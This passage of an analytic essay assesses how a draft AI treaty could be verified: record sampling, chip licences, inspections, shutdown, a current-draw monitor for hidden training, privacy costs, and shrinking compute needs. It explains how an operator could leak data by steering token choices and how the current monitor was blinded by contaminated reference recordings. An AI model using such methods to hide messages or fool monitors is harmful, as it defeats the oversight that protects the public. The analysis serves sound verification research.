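Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records, however large the cluster was. In the example of 10,000 chips, 0.1% of a month's work is about 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft requires approval. (This assumes that every record stands for the same amount of computing.)

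A forbidden job could still run inside the cluster. The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results, but it can't do that completely. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so an operator could choose words that spell out a hidden message. Even if inspectors replay the answers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

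This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer. Making the models' calculations exactly reproducible would close much of the gap, and recent work suggests this can be done without slowing them much. The proposal also relies on inspectors to make sure that the cluster has no other outside connection. It is meant for clusters of 100,000 chips or more, but nobody has yet tested the complete device on real hardware.

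### Checking a chip's current against its declared work

Kimpson tested a more direct check on one H200 chip by measuring the current it drew. His monitor learned only from recordings of declared work, in which the chip processed prompts, generated replies or sat idle. It raised an alarm when the current differed from these recordings, so it used an allowlist of electrical patterns. Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, it needed no examples of training.

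The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, under each of five kinds of disguise. It also ran continuously on a day when Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training among periods of inference. The recording cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during 28 minutes when the chip was generating replies, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour.

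The recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised the alarm during almost all of the chip's idle time, which makes the mistake easy to notice. When he mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised training completely, so the chip appeared to be complying. An authority would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run hidden training of its own to confirm that the alarm still works.

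Each new kind of work also needs a new recording, even if the work is harmless. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time because nobody had declared it. The alarm is correct under default deny, but a data centre that often changes its software would need frequent visits from inspectors. The test covered one chip running a very small model, so it doesn't show how many recordings a large data centre would need.

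### Which of these methods exist

An authority could start with registers, cameras and inspectors, because these need little new technology. Nvidia's H100 also offers confidential computing, which can encrypt a job and attest to the software running it, though as of 2024 it worked only for jobs on a single chip. Most of the other methods are still designs or laboratory tests.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
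|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Where the declared chips are | Possible now |
| Inspectors reading code | What a declared job is meant to do | Possible now, if the operator allows it |
| Expiring licence in the chip | That the chip has permission to run | Design |
| Signature for each job, or firmware limited to approved code | That the job is on the list | Two to five years, estimated in 2024 |
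| FlexHEG | Many kinds of claim about a job | Design |
| Repeating samples | That a declared job took place | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Hashes of all traffic | That the operator hasn't changed the records | Design, with some software simulation |
| Supply current | That the work resembles the declared work | Tested on one chip |

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips since a report published almost two years earlier. An agreement that began soon would therefore depend mostly on people inside data centres.

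### Chips that nobody can vouch for

The draft treaty lets data centres keep running existing AI models. It requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared building, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. If the available methods of checking can't give enough assurance, Article VII requires the operator to switch the chips off, even without evidence of a forbidden job, and somebody has to keep checking that they stay off.

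Training runs below 10^22 operations need no approval. Above that level, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the data centre. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which the draft calls a whitelist.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown a dependable last resort, since one switch can cut the power to every chip in a building. Shutdown solves the authority's problem, but it also cuts off the data centre's customers, who may have done nothing wrong. A hospital that relied on the data centre would lose its service because inspectors lacked a good enough sensor. Saltzer and Schroeder counted blocking an authorized user in this way as a security failure.

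### What an approving authority would need

The authority would first need a reasonably complete register of chips. The draft gives each country 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers where possible. Countries must update the list at least every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. The research group Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Some of the rest belong to unidentified companies, and rules for declared data centres won't affect those chips unless they have built-in licences.

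The authority also needs to see secret code, or have a substitute that both sides trust. For runs above 10^22 operations, the draft requires access to all the training code and data. Inspectors can read the material only under supervision and can't take copies away. They might still see medical records or trade secrets, and a government might refuse to show a rival's inspectors how its best model works.

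Petrie points out that a thief who stole the keys that sign licences could issue unlimited licences, and that someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable the chips. He suggests keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate on each signature. His calculations allow for a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two licences a day for each circuit, which is about 23,000 signatures a second. Machines would therefore have to sign automatically, and the keys could not just be stored in a vault. Licences would need to last for days so that a broken connection didn't stop the chips.

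Approvals also have to be fast. The data centre in the earlier example could complete 10^22 operations in 42 minutes, so a week's wait for two inspectors could be far longer than the job itself. The draft lets the authority approve some small changes in advance and treat safer kinds of work, such as medical technology, more leniently. It sets no deadline for the inspectors, though it lets the head of the authority tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days, if delay would be dangerous.

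An organisation whose job is refused should be able to appeal. The draft has a procedure for disputes between countries, but its article on training gives companies and universities no right of appeal. An inspector could therefore block a competitor's harmless project and justify the refusal as caution. Published reasons, a deadline and an independent panel would make this harder. Petrie and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a set of "irrevocably allowed" jobs that no later rule could forbid.

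### Whether the case against locked computers still applies

Doctorow and Zittrain were mainly concerned with computers that people own and carry around, which are very different from a data centre full of AI chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were advanced AI chips for data centres. A lock on those chips would leave almost all other computers unaffected. The draft's limit of 16 H100s also exempts nearly all individuals, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

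The objection that a lock leaves an owner helpless is much weaker for large data centres. An openly declared check there isn't spyware, and a company that dislikes it can afford lawyers. These centres are also few, and inspectors can visit them, like the aircraft and nuclear power stations that Doctorow himself hesitated over. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

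The privacy objection remains strong because the information at risk often belongs to customers rather than to the owners of the computers. Millions of people may send private questions to models in one data centre. O'Gara and colleagues warn that controls on chips could help governments watch people and suppress legitimate activity. Current readings reveal little about anyone, and hashes alone don't reveal a conversation. But checking those hashes or repeating jobs requires the data itself, so the secure facility could become well suited to spying on people.

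Zittrain's objection also applies here, but supporters of the draft would answer it differently from supporters of an app store. The draft leaves researchers free to develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases. But it restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, however small the run, and any run above 10^22 operations may use only methods on the authority's list. The draft's supporters want to slow the development of new methods, because any of them might make a dangerous model easier to build. Whether that danger justifies losing some inventions depends mostly on how likely one thinks such a model is to cause a catastrophe.

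### If small machines become sufficient

Exempting personal computers is safe only while dangerous models need large clusters. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, an ability that now takes 10^24 operations to reach would take 10^22 in a little over four years, an amount sixteen H100s could perform in about a week.

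To keep dangerous abilities under the same control, the draft's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have already linked gaming graphics cards together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. The authority would eventually have to include such cards, which would make every home with a powerful gaming computer a possible site.

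Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They argue that the authority could still control the data centres it knew about, because it monitors each chip there whatever the limit is. Their analysis leaves out gaming cards, which would make hidden sites even harder to find.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They rely instead on the draft's restrictions on research to keep general AI from becoming more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where some of them work, and punish those who broke the rules. This would leave people's computers alone but limit what researchers may study and publish, which many people would find harder to accept than a locked phone. If the restrictions failed, the authority would have to give up the ban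 or build a check that owners couldn't remove into ordinary computers, the outcome Doctorow warned about.
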